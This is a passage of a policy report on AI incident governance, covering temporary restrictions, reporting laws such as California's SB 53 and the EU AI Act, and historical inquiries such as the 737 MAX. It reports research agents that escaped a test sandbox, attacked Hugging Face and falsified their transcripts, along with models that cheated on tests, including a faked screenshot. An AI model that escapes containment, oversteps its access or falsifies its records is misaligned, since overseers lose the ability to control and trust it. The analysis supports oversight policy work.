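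Suspending a public model is harder to reverse, because restoring access does not undo a day of disruption at a hospital that depends on it. Lieu's bill addresses this by having officials consider moving such users to a backup system or an older version.

The events of July and August suggest how long a first restriction would need to last. Suppose that on 20 July, when OpenAI realised what its research agents had done, the government had stopped them from using tools. A 14-day order would have expired on 3 August, when the outside investigators still had too few transcripts to be confident and OpenAI did not yet want to collect more. A pending renewal decision would have given the company a strong reason to collect them. A 30-day order would have run until 19 August, when OpenAI received a draft that described how the agents had falsified their records. Officials could then have let most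 research resume under new controls while keeping the model behind most of the attack switched off.

The hardest part to design is what happens if the restriction is due to expire before the investigators have finished. If it lapses automatically, a developer gains by handing over evidence slowly, but if it continues automatically, a company could be kept idle for months because the investigators are short-staffed. The law could let the restriction lapse unless the investigators certified that the danger continued or that the developer was withholding evidence. The developer would then gain by cooperating, but the investigators would have more power over its business than the NTSB has over an airline, and the developer's engineers might speak to them less freely.

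No bill before Congress appears to work this way. The closest public proposal came on 22 November from Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wants developers to agree on a common limit to their models' capability until they can monitor them better. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) explains that developers would have to agree on how to measure capability and on what a developer must demonstrate before exceeding the limit.

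Pachocki's limit would apply before an accident as well as after one, and would depend on progress in monitoring rather than an investigator's findings. It would also be hard to measure. He suggests several measures, including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. But developers test on different data, and later training can make a model more capable without changing the perplexity measured earlier, so he proposes combining measures. A restriction after an incident could avoid much of this difficulty by naming a particular model and the kinds of work it must stop doing.

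## Do the reporting rules bring AI incidents to light early enough?

Investigators cannot start work, and officials cannot impose temporary restrictions, until they hear that something has gone wrong. The companies themselves disclosed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. California already had a law meant to bring such events to light, but it probably did not require OpenAI to report this one.

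In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) justify reporting laws on the usual grounds that AI companies know far more about their systems than governments do and may be reluctant to volunteer bad news. Whether a law gets governments this information in time depends on how long developers may wait to report and, even more, on which events they must report.

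### The main reporting duties

The European Union, California and New York have written reporting rules specifically for AI. A US federal law on cyberattacks, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA), could cover some of the same events.

| | EU AI Act, Article 73 | EU code of practice | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | US federal, CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
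| Who reports | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Signatories that make the most capable general-purpose models | Frontier developers | Large frontier developers | Critical infrastructure companies that suffer a cyberattack |
| To whom | National product safety regulators | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | CISA |
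| Trigger | Serious incident | Serious incident, including a serious cybersecurity breach | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, defined as in California | Substantial cyber incident |
| Deadline | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 72 hours |
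| Deadline runs from | Awareness of the incident | Awareness of the model's involvement | Discovery | Determination or reasonable belief that an incident occurred | Reasonable belief that an incident occurred |
| Near misses | No | No, though a report may include data on them | Only certain deception by a model | As in California | No |
| Public | No duty to publish | No duty to publish | No; anonymised yearly summary from 2027 | No duty to publish | No duty to publish |
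| In effect | In practice, probably 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Underlying duty since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | When CISA's final rule takes effect |

The EU AI Act treats a system as high-risk if it is part of certain regulated products or is used in one of eight listed areas, such as education and the courts. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) concludes that AI agents are not necessarily high-risk. In 2026 the EU postponed the obligations for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system. The reporting duty in Article 73 binds only providers of high-risk systems, so it will probably have little practical effect before then.

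Separate European rules cover general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. Companies that make the most capable ones must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed, sets deadlines for these reports. The European Commission could not enforce the legal duty to report until 2 August 2026, about three weeks after the attack on Hugging Face.

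New York first planned to tie reporting to the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or a billion dollars in damage. The final version instead adopts California's definition (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). Illinois has also copied it, so any fault in California's wording now affects three states.

CIRCIA requires the victim of a cyberattack, not the company whose software carried it out, to report the attack. Hugging Face would therefore have had to report, but only if it counted as critical infrastructure. CISA has also been slow to write the rule that brings this duty into force, and postponed it from October 2025 to 2026. Companies listed on an American stock exchange must tell investors about a cyberattack within four business days of judging it material, but neither OpenAI nor Hugging Face was listed in July.

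### When the deadline starts

All these deadlines start when the company learns of an incident, not when it happens. This is fair, since nobody can report what they have not noticed, but it means a short deadline does not speed up detection. In the Medicare case, a 15-day limit would have brought OpenAI's warning forward by two weeks but would not have helped the company notice the breach sooner.

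Companies also tend to learn about incidents in stages. An engineer may see strange traffic one week, suspect the company's own agents the next and confirm it a month later. Article 73 deals with this by requiring a report as soon as the provider finds a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the incident, with the deadlines in the table as outer limits. New York's wording is similar. California's law specifies only that the 15 days begin when the developer discovers the incident, and a cautious lawyer could read "discovers" as "confirms". OpenAI explained its delay in Australia by saying it wanted to understand more of the facts first, which shows how easily a company can come to adopt that reading without meaning to hide anything.

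A deadline that runs from discovery also favours companies that do not look for incidents. Anthropic found its fourth incident seven months after the event, and it would have met any deadline in the table by reporting promptly once it knew. If it had never searched, it would have had nothing to report. Automated monitoring helps, but it is not enough. Sidhu and colleagues cite research by Yan and others on incidents in cloud services that run generative AI, in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3 percent of the incidents. A duty to report therefore needs to come with a duty to keep records and search them.

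### California's definition and the attack on Hugging Face

An event is a critical safety incident under SB 53 if it meets any one of four descriptions.

One description covers unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, where this results in death or bodily injury. It does not apply to the attack on Hugging Face, regardless of what the agents took, because nobody was physically hurt.

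Another covers actual harm from a catastrophic risk. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single event. The attack was the right type of event, because the law specifically includes cyberattacks that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, but it did far too little damage to meet the threshold.

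Loss of control over a model also counts, but only if it causes death or bodily injury. About 700 agents attacked a company that nobody had asked them to attack. Most people would call that a loss of control, but again it doesn't qualify here because nobody was injured. These three descriptions would also exclude a case in which an agent copied a million patients' medical records, unless the financial damage exceeded a billion dollars.

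The last description does not require an injury. It applies when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it, and the episode must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

When Arnold and Llerena applied this test in July, they could not say whether the agents had deceived OpenAI, since the agents might just have used every available means to solve their task. The outside investigators have since found falsified transcripts, which strengthen the case for deception because a developer relies on transcripts to see what its agents are doing. But a lawyer for OpenAI could argue that the agents were only trying to cheat a scorer they imagined, and that this did not subvert anything OpenAI was using to control them.

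Readers of SB 53 disagree about its exception for evaluations. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, and the wording supports them. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking in a controlled environment, not deception, let alone an attack on a real company. On that reading, the exception does not excuse OpenAI from reporting.

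The remaining condition is catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena consider the hardest to meet. The attack may not meet it, since it caused limited financial harm and no physical injury. Almost every improvement in a model's abilities also raises the risk of catastrophe a little, so a small increase may not be enough. Ajeya Cotra's warning about an AI takeover would support the opposite conclusion. The developer has 15 days to report an incident, but reasonable people could disagree for months about whether this one meets the condition.

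The state agreed with OpenAI. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. He spoke nine days before OpenAI received the draft describing the falsified records, so he could not have taken them into account. A spokesperson for the office later said the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable", which is sensible, but this was not an ordinary cybersecurity incident.

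Arnold and Llerena object to the test more than to the state's answer. Developers often cannot tell whether a model deceived them, or whether the danger has grown, until someone investigates. In this case the best evidence of deception came from outside researchers on their third visit. If a law requires a report only after such findings, the report will often come after the investigation it was supposed to prompt.

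### The European definitions and the same attack

Article 73 would not have applied to the attack even without the postponement, because OpenAI's agents were not operating as a high-risk system. If they had been, the duty to report would have depended almost entirely on whether the attack caused one of the harms on the EU's list.

Nobody died or suffered serious harm to their health. A platform for sharing models is very unlikely to count as critical infrastructure, and Hugging Face shut the agents out within days, so the attack did not cause the "serious and irreversible" disruption that the Act describes. Serious harm to property is arguable because the agents compromised the company's servers, though no lasting damage has come to light. The most likely ground for reporting the attack is a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. The agents might have caused such a breach if they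 took Europeans' personal data, but KQED reported in July that it was still unclear whether they had taken any customer or partner data.

The code of practice fits the attack better because it explicitly mentions cyberattacks and sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible, so a report to the EU's AI Office would have been due by 25 July.

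Testing also complicates the European case, because the AI Act generally does not apply to research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. The argument that OpenAI owed Europe a report is therefore strongest for GPT-5.6 Sol, the public model, which ran only a small share of the agents. Market release is a poor legal boundary because developers tend to run their most capable models internally, with the fewest safeguards.

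### Whether anyone filed a report

No official incident report about the attack has become public. According to KQED, an OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement and other government authorities. That could refer to anything from a phone call to the FBI to a formal notice to California.

Outsiders could not check whether a report had been filed, because the text of the law in LegiScan's *CA SB53* exempts incident reports from California's public records act. Hugging Face could have submitted its own report through the Office of Emergency Services' confidential portal, which Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* describes as open to developers and members of the public. From January 2027, the office must give the governor and the legislature a yearly anonymized summary of the reports it has received. Until then, even legislators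 have trouble judging the law. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI for unfair competition and creating a public nuisance. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that, according to the complaint, OpenAI told his office in response to a subpoena that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. These were the company's own reports, not confirmed attacks on outsiders, and no court has tested the allegations. But if the figure is even roughly right, the public had heard of only a fraction of these events.

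Bonta's complaint alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and withheld "the full universe of incidents known to the company" (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI replied that it had made an extensive and transparent effort to understand the problem, and that the suit singled it out for something every major AI lab had found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). If that is true, a subpoena to one company will not reveal how common the problem is, and only a reporting duty on all the major labs could.

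### What follows a report

An incident report under California's SB 53 can be very short. It must give the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and whether it involved internal use of a model. Arnold and Llerena list what officials would still need to know about a case like Hugging Face: how hard it was to escape the test environment, what instructions and incentives the models had, how long the company took to notice, whether it had seen similar incidents before, and when it plans to restart. SB 53 does not require developers to include any of this in an incident report.

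Large frontier developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, normally every three months. These summaries are one of the few ways a government finds out about unreleased models. Officials could learn from them that a company is running something dangerous, but they are a poor substitute for notice of a break-in.

European rules go further on investigation. Under Article 73, a provider that reports a serious incident must investigate it, assess the risk and correct the fault. It must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. A similar rule for internal testing might have preserved the agents' messages that OpenAI erased in early July when it replaced the software store. Signatories of the code of practice must include a root cause analysis in their reports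 and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

In both cases the company investigates itself and reports to the regulator, which does not have to publish what it receives. None of the five sets of rules gives an independent investigator a right to the evidence. Regulators have their own powers to demand documents, so a report may lead to an official inquiry, depending on their staff and priorities.

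California may go a little further. In November, the state's Government Operations Agency published a report that proposes letting officials order the emergency shutdown of a dangerous model. The Office of Emergency Services would have to investigate after every such order and identify the lessons, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. The report also proposes that licensed outside assessors give regulators their unredacted findings, whereas METR could not publish its findings at Anthropic unredacted. The state would apparently not have to investigate an incident that ended before anyone ordered a shutdown, as the attack on Hugging Face did.

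The information also has to reach someone who can use it, or the company's work in reporting it does little good. California's Office of Emergency Services may not have the expertise to judge a report about a new way for agents to escape. Arnold and Llerena point out that some state laws restrict how agencies share what they learn about a company's internal use of models. They think the federal government would have to take the lead when an incident threatens national security.

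### What public databases add

Anyone can use the public databases without waiting for a regulator. The AI Incident Database has the broadest definition, accepting any event of "alleged harm or near harm" to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is implicated. The attack on Hugging Face qualifies, and so would a failed attack. The database ranks contributors on a leaderboard to encourage more reports.

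The OECD runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents from the news. It classes an event as an incident if AI led to harm, such as injury, damage to property or a violation of human rights, and as a hazard if harm was only possible. In 2025 the OECD published a common reporting framework based on the same definition of an incident. It hopes governments and companies will adopt the framework as a global benchmark. If they did, a researcher could compare a Japanese report with a Californian one, which is difficult now because definitions and forms differ.

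Databases like these are useful for finding patterns across companies and countries, but they are less reliable for counting incidents. Contributors to the AI Incident Database have applied several classification schemes, none of them to every entry. The OECD's automatic labels can also be wrong. According to the summary of one OECD entry, *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies. The software nevertheless labelled the event a hazard rather than an incident, on the grounds that the underlying article described no realised harm, so a count of incidents alone would miss it.

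Even with accurate labels, it would be unclear how to count incidents. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. OpenAI's figure of more than 80 losses of control depends on the answer, because the attack on Hugging Face alone involved hundreds of agents and many separate break-ins over several days.

A more serious limitation, as Dixon and Frase pointed out, is that the databases depend on the press. Reporters sometimes find what a company has not disclosed. Reuters linked OpenAI's agents to the takeover of a German website in May, which the company had not made public, according to Mission Local. But journalists usually need a victim, a leak or an announcement to learn of an incident. KQED observed in July that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes by their models. Meta did so soon afterwards. The other developers may have had no escapes to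 disclose, may not have looked for any, or may have found some and not disclosed them.

### How widely to report near misses

OpenAI had a near miss shortly before the attack on Hugging Face, when its agents took over an internal software store in late June. No one outside the company was harmed, and no law in the table clearly required a report. Suppose the law had covered such events, and OpenAI had discovered this one on 5 July, when its security investigation began. Under a 15-day limit, the report would have been due on 20 July, a week after the attack ended. Under a 48-hour limit, it would have been due on 7 July, the day OpenAI approved the restart and four days before the attack.

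An official who read the report that day might have asked whether the agents could still communicate through the new store, which they could. The official might also have filed the report without following up. Early notice makes it possible to intervene, but someone competent still has to do it.

This example also shows why changing only the deadline or only the definition would not be enough. A 48-hour deadline is useless if the event is not reportable, and a wide definition without a shorter deadline would have brought in this report too late. Arnold and Llerena would base the duty to report on whether an event is likely to change what governments and the public know about the risks. They suggest three types of event: unexpected behaviour, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security. Theft of a model or loss of control over one should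 count even if it harms nobody. Their reasoning is hard to dispute, because the government will hear about an AI system that kills 50 people even without a reporting rule.

Opponents worry about the volume of reports. In METR's tests, AI models routinely tried to cheat on the hardest tasks. One model asked to update a web application made a screenshot of a fake version instead. If every such attempt counted as a near miss, a single round of testing could produce hundreds of reports, and a small state office could overlook the one that described a break-in. Developers already struggle with their own alerts. Sidhu and colleagues warn that automated monitoring heavily burdens the people who must separate real incidents from false alarms, and that the burden may become harder to manage as systems grow.

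Reporting also has drawbacks. Engineers may have to stop containing an incident to write about it. A detailed description of how agents escaped could reveal trade secrets or help an attacker, and logs may contain users' private conversations. Arnold and Llerena add that a badly drafted reporting duty can discourage careful checks. If a law ties reporting to a company's risk assessments but sets no minimum standard for them, the company has an incentive to assess less.

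The burden would depend mostly on which incidents the law covers. A rule that covered agents breaking into systems they had no permission to use would probably produce a manageable number of reports. OpenAI has counted a little over 80 losses of control. Anthropic found four serious break-ins after searching hundreds of millions of transcripts. Even several hundred such events a year across the industry would be fewer than the aviation accidents and incidents the NTSB already handles. The number will probably rise as companies run more agents and search more carefully, but it would have to rise a long way before an agency could not read all the reports.

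Lesser misbehaviour, such as a faked screenshot, could go into periodic reports. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports for most events because engineers can deal with the problem first, and because the law could allow companies to combine cases and remove identifying details. They would keep immediate notice for a small number of severe incidents, with a full account to follow. Their plan works for cheating on tests but is too slow for events like the one in the software store. They say that incidents like the attack on Hugging Face may allow more time for reporting, yet a quarterly report covering early July would have reached officials in October. For an escape or a break-in, a short notice within two days and a fuller report later would be a small burden on the developer and would give officials a chance to act.

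California is moving toward broader and faster reporting. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered state agencies on 18 September to recommend how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents", according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The report in November recommended expanding the reporting duty and cutting the deadline from 15 days to 48 hours, as CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* explains. It also recommended extending legal protection for whistleblowers to contractors and former employees, who may be the only people able to reveal an incident that a company has kept quiet.

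OpenAI's leaders opposed an earlier, tougher California bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024. The company now wants the state to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Scott Wiener, who wrote both bills and so has a stake in the question, believes the vetoed one would have covered the attack on Hugging Face.

Any new version will also have to fit with whatever Congress does. SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal reporting rule in place of its own if the federal rule is at least roughly as strict, according to the text on Counsel Stack. The federal rule does not have to require developers to report to California. Accepting it would spare developers from reporting the same event twice, but the state could then lose its own early notice of incidents at companies based there.

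In *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report, Ziosi and twelve colleagues (2026) treat SB 53 as a first step meant mainly to produce evidence for later laws. They argue that California must make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and must decide how to sort the reports. Arnold and Llerena would let an agency revise the list of reportable events as it learns which ones matter, so that officials could drop categories that had become routine without a new law.

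Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly with the legislature to put "full incident reporting" into law. Legislators could introduce bills from 7 December. Until such a law passes, a developer in California can still have an escape like the one in June without telling anyone.

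## Do investigations deliver facts before decisions have to be made?

Investigators can start sooner when incidents are reported promptly, but they still need time, and the people who have to respond may be unable or unwilling to wait. No public body appears to have finished an inquiry into a frontier developer's agents, so the best evidence on timing comes from older cases. Governments have used commissions of inquiry to calm disputes since the early twentieth century. In aviation, investigators have often still been collecting the wreckage of one aircraft when regulators had to decide whether another could fly.

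### The Dogger Bank incident

In October 1904 Russia was at war with Japan and was sending its Baltic Fleet around the world to join the fighting. The crews had heard rumours that Japanese torpedo boats were hiding in European waters. On the night of 21–22 October, near the Dogger Bank in the North Sea, they mistook trawlers from the English port of Hull for torpedo boats and opened fire. Two fishermen died, six were wounded and one trawler sank. In the confusion the Russians also shelled their own cruiser *Aurora*.

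Britain was Japan's ally. The Royal Navy prepared 28 battleships for action, and British cruisers followed the Russians down the coast of Portugal. Under diplomatic pressure, the Russian government agreed to investigate. The Russian admiral, Zinovy Rozhestvensky, stopped at the Spanish port of Vigo, left behind the officers considered responsible, and sailed on 1 November. Ten days later the British government told its navy that the crisis was over.

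The two governments did not sign an agreement on the inquiry until 25 November (*Declaration Between the United Kingdom and Russia*, UK Treaty Series, 1904). The agreement relied on the Hague Convention of 1899, which provided for international commissions to settle disputed facts, but it also required the commissioners to decide who was responsible and how much blame they deserved. Britain, Russia, France and the United States would each supply a naval officer, those four would choose a fifth, and the commission would decide by majority vote. Both governments promised to give it information "to the utmost extent which they may find possible", which allowed them to withhold some of it. No officer from the *Aurora* testified, and Russia did not produce the ship's logs.

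The commissioners began sitting in Paris on 9 January 1905 and reported on 26 February, about four months after the shooting. The American ambassador in London sent a translation of their findings to Washington (Choate, 1905, *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State*). All five agreed that the trawlers had done nothing hostile. A majority found that there had been no torpedo boats nearby, that Rozhestvensky was responsible for the firing and that it was not justified. The Russian commissioner dissented, insisting that suspicious vessels had approached the fleet. The commissioners could not work out why the ships had kept firing to port. They also declared that nothing in their findings discredited the admiral's military qualities or humanity.

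When a rumour spread before the verdict that it would favour Russia, British anger was nearly as dangerous as in the first days after the shooting, according to Papers Past's *The North Sea Outrage*, a newspaper article of the time. But people in Britain also accepted that their country was bound by the report of a commission it had agreed to. They liked the actual verdict much better than the rumoured one. The Spectator (1905) thought it met "the justice of the case", and Russia paid £66,000 in compensation.

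The report cannot have prevented a war in autumn 1904, because it appeared three months after the crisis ended. The promise of an inquiry probably helped, since it let the British government hold back without seeming to give in. Russia also had a strong reason to compromise, because it could hardly fight a second war. The findings alone did not produce the compensation either. The Press Association's *North Sea Commission* reported from Paris that Russia's representatives offered to pay in mid-February, while still arguing that the firing was justified. The commissioners' main contribution was an account that let Britain say its fishermen were innocent and Russia say its admiral was honourable.

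Few governments have followed this example. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* counts five commissions of inquiry that the court has administered since 1899. Some international commissions have been much slower. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* dates the report on the *Tubantia*, a Dutch steamer sunk by a torpedo in March 1916, to February 1922, more than three years after the First World War ended.

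### The Bryan treaties and Manchuria

William Jennings Bryan, the US Secretary of State, tried to make this kind of delay a legal duty. In 1913 and 1914 he signed treaties with about 30 countries, including Britain and France. Under a typical treaty, the two countries had to submit any dispute they could not settle through diplomacy to a permanent five-person commission. The commission had a year to report, and neither country could declare war or start fighting in the meantime. Afterwards each was free to act as it wished. Bryan thought few governments would still want a war after a year.

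The design addressed two problems that an AI investigation body would face. Governments were supposed to choose the commissioners in advance, so that they would not have to negotiate over members during a crisis. Under the treaties with France, Sweden and China, the commission could also recommend temporary measures to protect each side's rights while it worked, much as a modern investigator can issue an urgent recommendation.

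No crisis ever tested Bryan's idea. His commissions are known to have been used only once, in the early 1990s, when Chile and the United States settled the compensation for a 1976 murder in Washington. By then there was no risk of war. The treaties are evidence that governments will promise to wait, but not that they will keep the promise when waiting harms their interests.

The members of the League of Nations had made a similar promise when they founded it after the First World War. On 18 September 1931, officers of the Japanese army guarding a railway in Manchuria, in north-eastern China, set off a small explosion on the line near the city of Mukden and blamed Chinese soldiers. Japanese troops held the city by the next day. China appealed to the League, whose Council noted on 30 September that Japan had promised to withdraw its troops to the railway zone, but the army kept advancing.

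The Council did not agree to send a commission until 10 December. Japan itself had proposed the inquiry, and the Council's resolution barred the commissioners from interfering with either side's military arrangements. The five members, led by Lord Lytton of Britain, travelled by way of the United States and reached Tokyo on 29 February 1932. The next day, local leaders backed by the Japanese army proclaimed a new state, Manchukuo, in Manchuria.

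Lytton's commission reached Manchuria in April and sent the League a preliminary report at the end of the month. It signed its final report on 4 September. Japan formally recognised Manchukuo on 15 September, before the League published the report in early October. The commissioners concluded that the Japanese army's operations on the night of the explosion were not legitimate self-defence, and that Manchukuo had not arisen from a genuine independence movement. Historians have largely agreed with them. When the League's Assembly endorsed their main conclusions in February 1933, Japan's delegation walked out, and the following month Japan gave notice that it was leaving the League.

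Lytton's commission was slower than the one in Paris, which had witnesses within reach and only a single night to explain. The main difference, though, was whether a government could gain from delay. In 1904 both governments wanted to avoid a war, and neither gained much by waiting, because the trawlers were already damaged and the Russian fleet was sailing away. In 1931 Japan could accept an inquiry and keep taking territory while the commissioners travelled. Even if they had reported by Christmas, Japanese troops would already have controlled much of Manchuria, though the League might then have refused to recognise a new state there before it was set up.

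An agreement to investigate an AI incident therefore delays the need for a decision only if the party under investigation also stops what it is doing. A developer that invites investigators in but keeps training the model in question is closer to Japan's position than to Russia's. Its motives may be entirely different, but it may have built several products on the model by the time the findings arrive.

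### The Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation investigators usually work under better conditions. The wreckage stays where it fell, and regulators can keep similar aircraft on the ground. After the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, investigators published useful facts more than three months before the second, but regulators let the aircraft keep flying.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on 29 October 2018, killing all 189 people on board. Searchers recovered the flight data recorder three days later. Indonesia's investigators soon told Boeing that one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, had sent false readings. On 7 November, nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to give pilots instructions for dealing with the problem. The investigators therefore influenced the first response before they published anything.

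Their preliminary report came out on 28 November. The two sensors had disagreed by about 20 degrees, and an automatic system had repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots fought to raise it. The same thing had happened on the aircraft's previous flight, but that crew switched off the electric motor that moves the tail and landed safely. The system, software called MCAS, relied on a single sensor. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals.

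Regulators could have grounded the aircraft at that point. The FAA instead relied on its instructions to pilots while Boeing worked on new software. In December 2018 the agency estimated that without a fix the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, but FAA officials judged that the instructions made the risk acceptable until the software was ready. The estimate became public at a congressional hearing a year later.

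On 10 March 2019, 102 days after the preliminary report, Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa and killed 157 people. A false sensor reading had set off MCAS again. The pilots had switched off the motor, as the FAA had instructed, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. China grounded the MAX the next day, and European regulators followed on 12 March. The FAA did not ground it until 13 March, when it cited satellite tracking data and evidence from the crash site that suggested a link to the Lion Air crash.

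None of these regulators waited for Ethiopia's preliminary report, which appeared on 4 April. They acted because two new aircraft of the same type had crashed in similar ways within five months. Indonesia published its final report in October 2019, while engineers and regulators were still deciding what Boeing had to change before the MAX could fly again. Ethiopia published its final report in December 2022, two years after the FAA let the aircraft return to service.

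The MAX case is strong evidence against expecting early facts to produce early action. The preliminary report came out in time and described the dangerous behaviour accurately. It did not establish how likely the same failure was on other aircraft or how well an average crew would cope, and the FAA relied on optimistic assumptions about both. An investigator confident enough to recommend a grounding on the same facts might have made it harder to refuse, but investigators rarely have that confidence a month after a crash.

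### The 2025 collision near Washington

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided over the Potomac River near Reagan National Airport, killing all 67 people aboard. The FAA restricted helicopter flights near the airport two days later, well before investigators had determined the cause.

The NTSB published its preliminary report on 11 March, 41 days after the collision. It also issued urgent recommendations to close part of the helicopter route near the airport whenever planes were using the runway the jet had been approaching, and to give helicopters another route. The FAA says it adopted them immediately, according to KIOS's *NTSB blames 'deep' systemic failures for deadly midair collision near Washington, D.C.*, an NPR story. The FAA made further changes permanent in January 2026, days before the NTSB met to vote on the cause.

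The board presented its findings on 27 January 2026. CBS News' *NTSB finds a series of "systemic failures" led to D.C. midair crash* (2026) reports that the members named the FAA's decision to place a helicopter route so close to a runway approach as part of the probable cause. Helicopters on the route passed at most 75 feet below landing aircraft. The army crew was probably flying about 100 feet higher than their instruments indicated, and almost certainly never saw the jet. A single controller was handling both helicopters and planes, and a burst of traffic had left him with 12 aircraft. He did not issue a safety alert when his equipment warned him of the conflict.

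Much of the evidence was available before the crash. The FAA had collected reports of more than 80 serious close calls between helicopters and passenger aircraft in recent years. "The data was in their own systems," said NTSB chair Jennifer Homendy, but the NTSB was the first to draw attention to the close calls.

The FAA had also missed or rejected several direct warnings:

- After a similar near miss in 2013, it rejected a recommendation to move the helicopter route away from the airport.
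- It refused to add more detail about helicopter routes to pilots' charts.
- In 2023 it turned down a regional supervisor's request to reduce traffic at the airport.
- Controllers in the tower repeatedly complained that the route left too little space between aircraft.
- It was supposed to review helicopter routes every year, but gave the board no evidence that it had done so recently.

Nobody was responsible for putting the reports together, which was part of the problem. An NTSB investigator told the hearing that the FAA had no standard definition of a near miss, so its staff could not easily compare airports or follow the trend over time. AP reported that the FAA and the army did not share all their safety data, and that army pilots often did not know they had been in a near miss.

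This is a reason to doubt that broader reporting of near misses will prevent disasters by itself. California's officials could receive every report of an AI agent escaping from a test and still miss the pattern if each company defined an escape differently and nobody had the job of comparing the reports. The collision is also an argument for a permanent investigator, because the NTSB took about six weeks to find a pattern that the FAA had overlooked for years.

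The final findings informed different decisions than the urgent recommendations did. By January 2026 the most dangerous part of the route had been closed for ten months. The board's new recommendations, which different counts put at between 40 and 50, dealt with problems that take longer to fix, such as controllers' training, safety culture at the FAA, and equipment that lets pilots see the positions of nearby aircraft. More than 30 went to the FAA, which promised only to consider them.

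### Accidents without a final report

Investigators finished both the American and the Indonesian inquiries, but many other air accident inquiries never produce a public final report, or produce one years late.

Annex 13 is the set of international rules for investigating air accidents. ACVFFI's *Publication of Final Accident Investigation Reports* (2025), a paper by a federation of crash victims' families, sets out the deadlines. The country in charge must send a preliminary report to the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, within 30 days. The country should publish the final report within 12 months if it can. If it misses that date, it must publish a statement on each anniversary of the accident, covering its progress and any safety issues.

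Mark Searle of the International Air Transport Association, the airlines' trade body, complained at a conference in Montreal on 12 November 2026 that countries publish final reports for only about half of the accidents they investigate under these rules. A Reuters story in Claims Journal, *Publication of Air Crash Probes Falls Short, Safety Advocates Say* (2026), quotes him as seeing no "forward trajectory". Ryan (2026), in *Half of International Air Accident Probes Lack Final Reports*, gives the underlying figures: investigators had completed reports on 140 of 268 accidents from 2018 to 2023. The count covers events that met the association's definition of an accident, on commercial passenger and cargo flights by turbine-powered aircraft of at least 12,540 pounds (about 5.7 tonnes).

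That count was already old, since *Publication of Final Reports*, a joint paper by IFATCA, the air traffic controllers' federation, and other industry groups, dates it to 30 June 2024. Other counts cover different years or accidents and give different figures. IATA, the airline trade body, gave a lower figure in *Improving the Timeliness of Final Accident Reports*, written with the Flight Safety Foundation (FSF) and IFALPA, and a higher one in *Driving Safety*, written with ICCAIA and IFALPA. Its latest figure is in the annual safety report it published in March 2026. FSF's *2025 Safety Report* (2026) draws on a separate database, and so does ICAO's *Status of Accident Investigation Reports*.

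| Source of the count | Years of the accidents | Share with a final report |
|---|---|---|
| IATA, FSF and IFALPA, data of February 2024 | 2018–2023 | 48% (124 of 256) |
| IFATCA, data of June 2024 | 2018–2023 | 52% (140 of 268) |
| IATA, ICCAIA and IFALPA, July 2025 | 2018–2023 | 57% of 269 |
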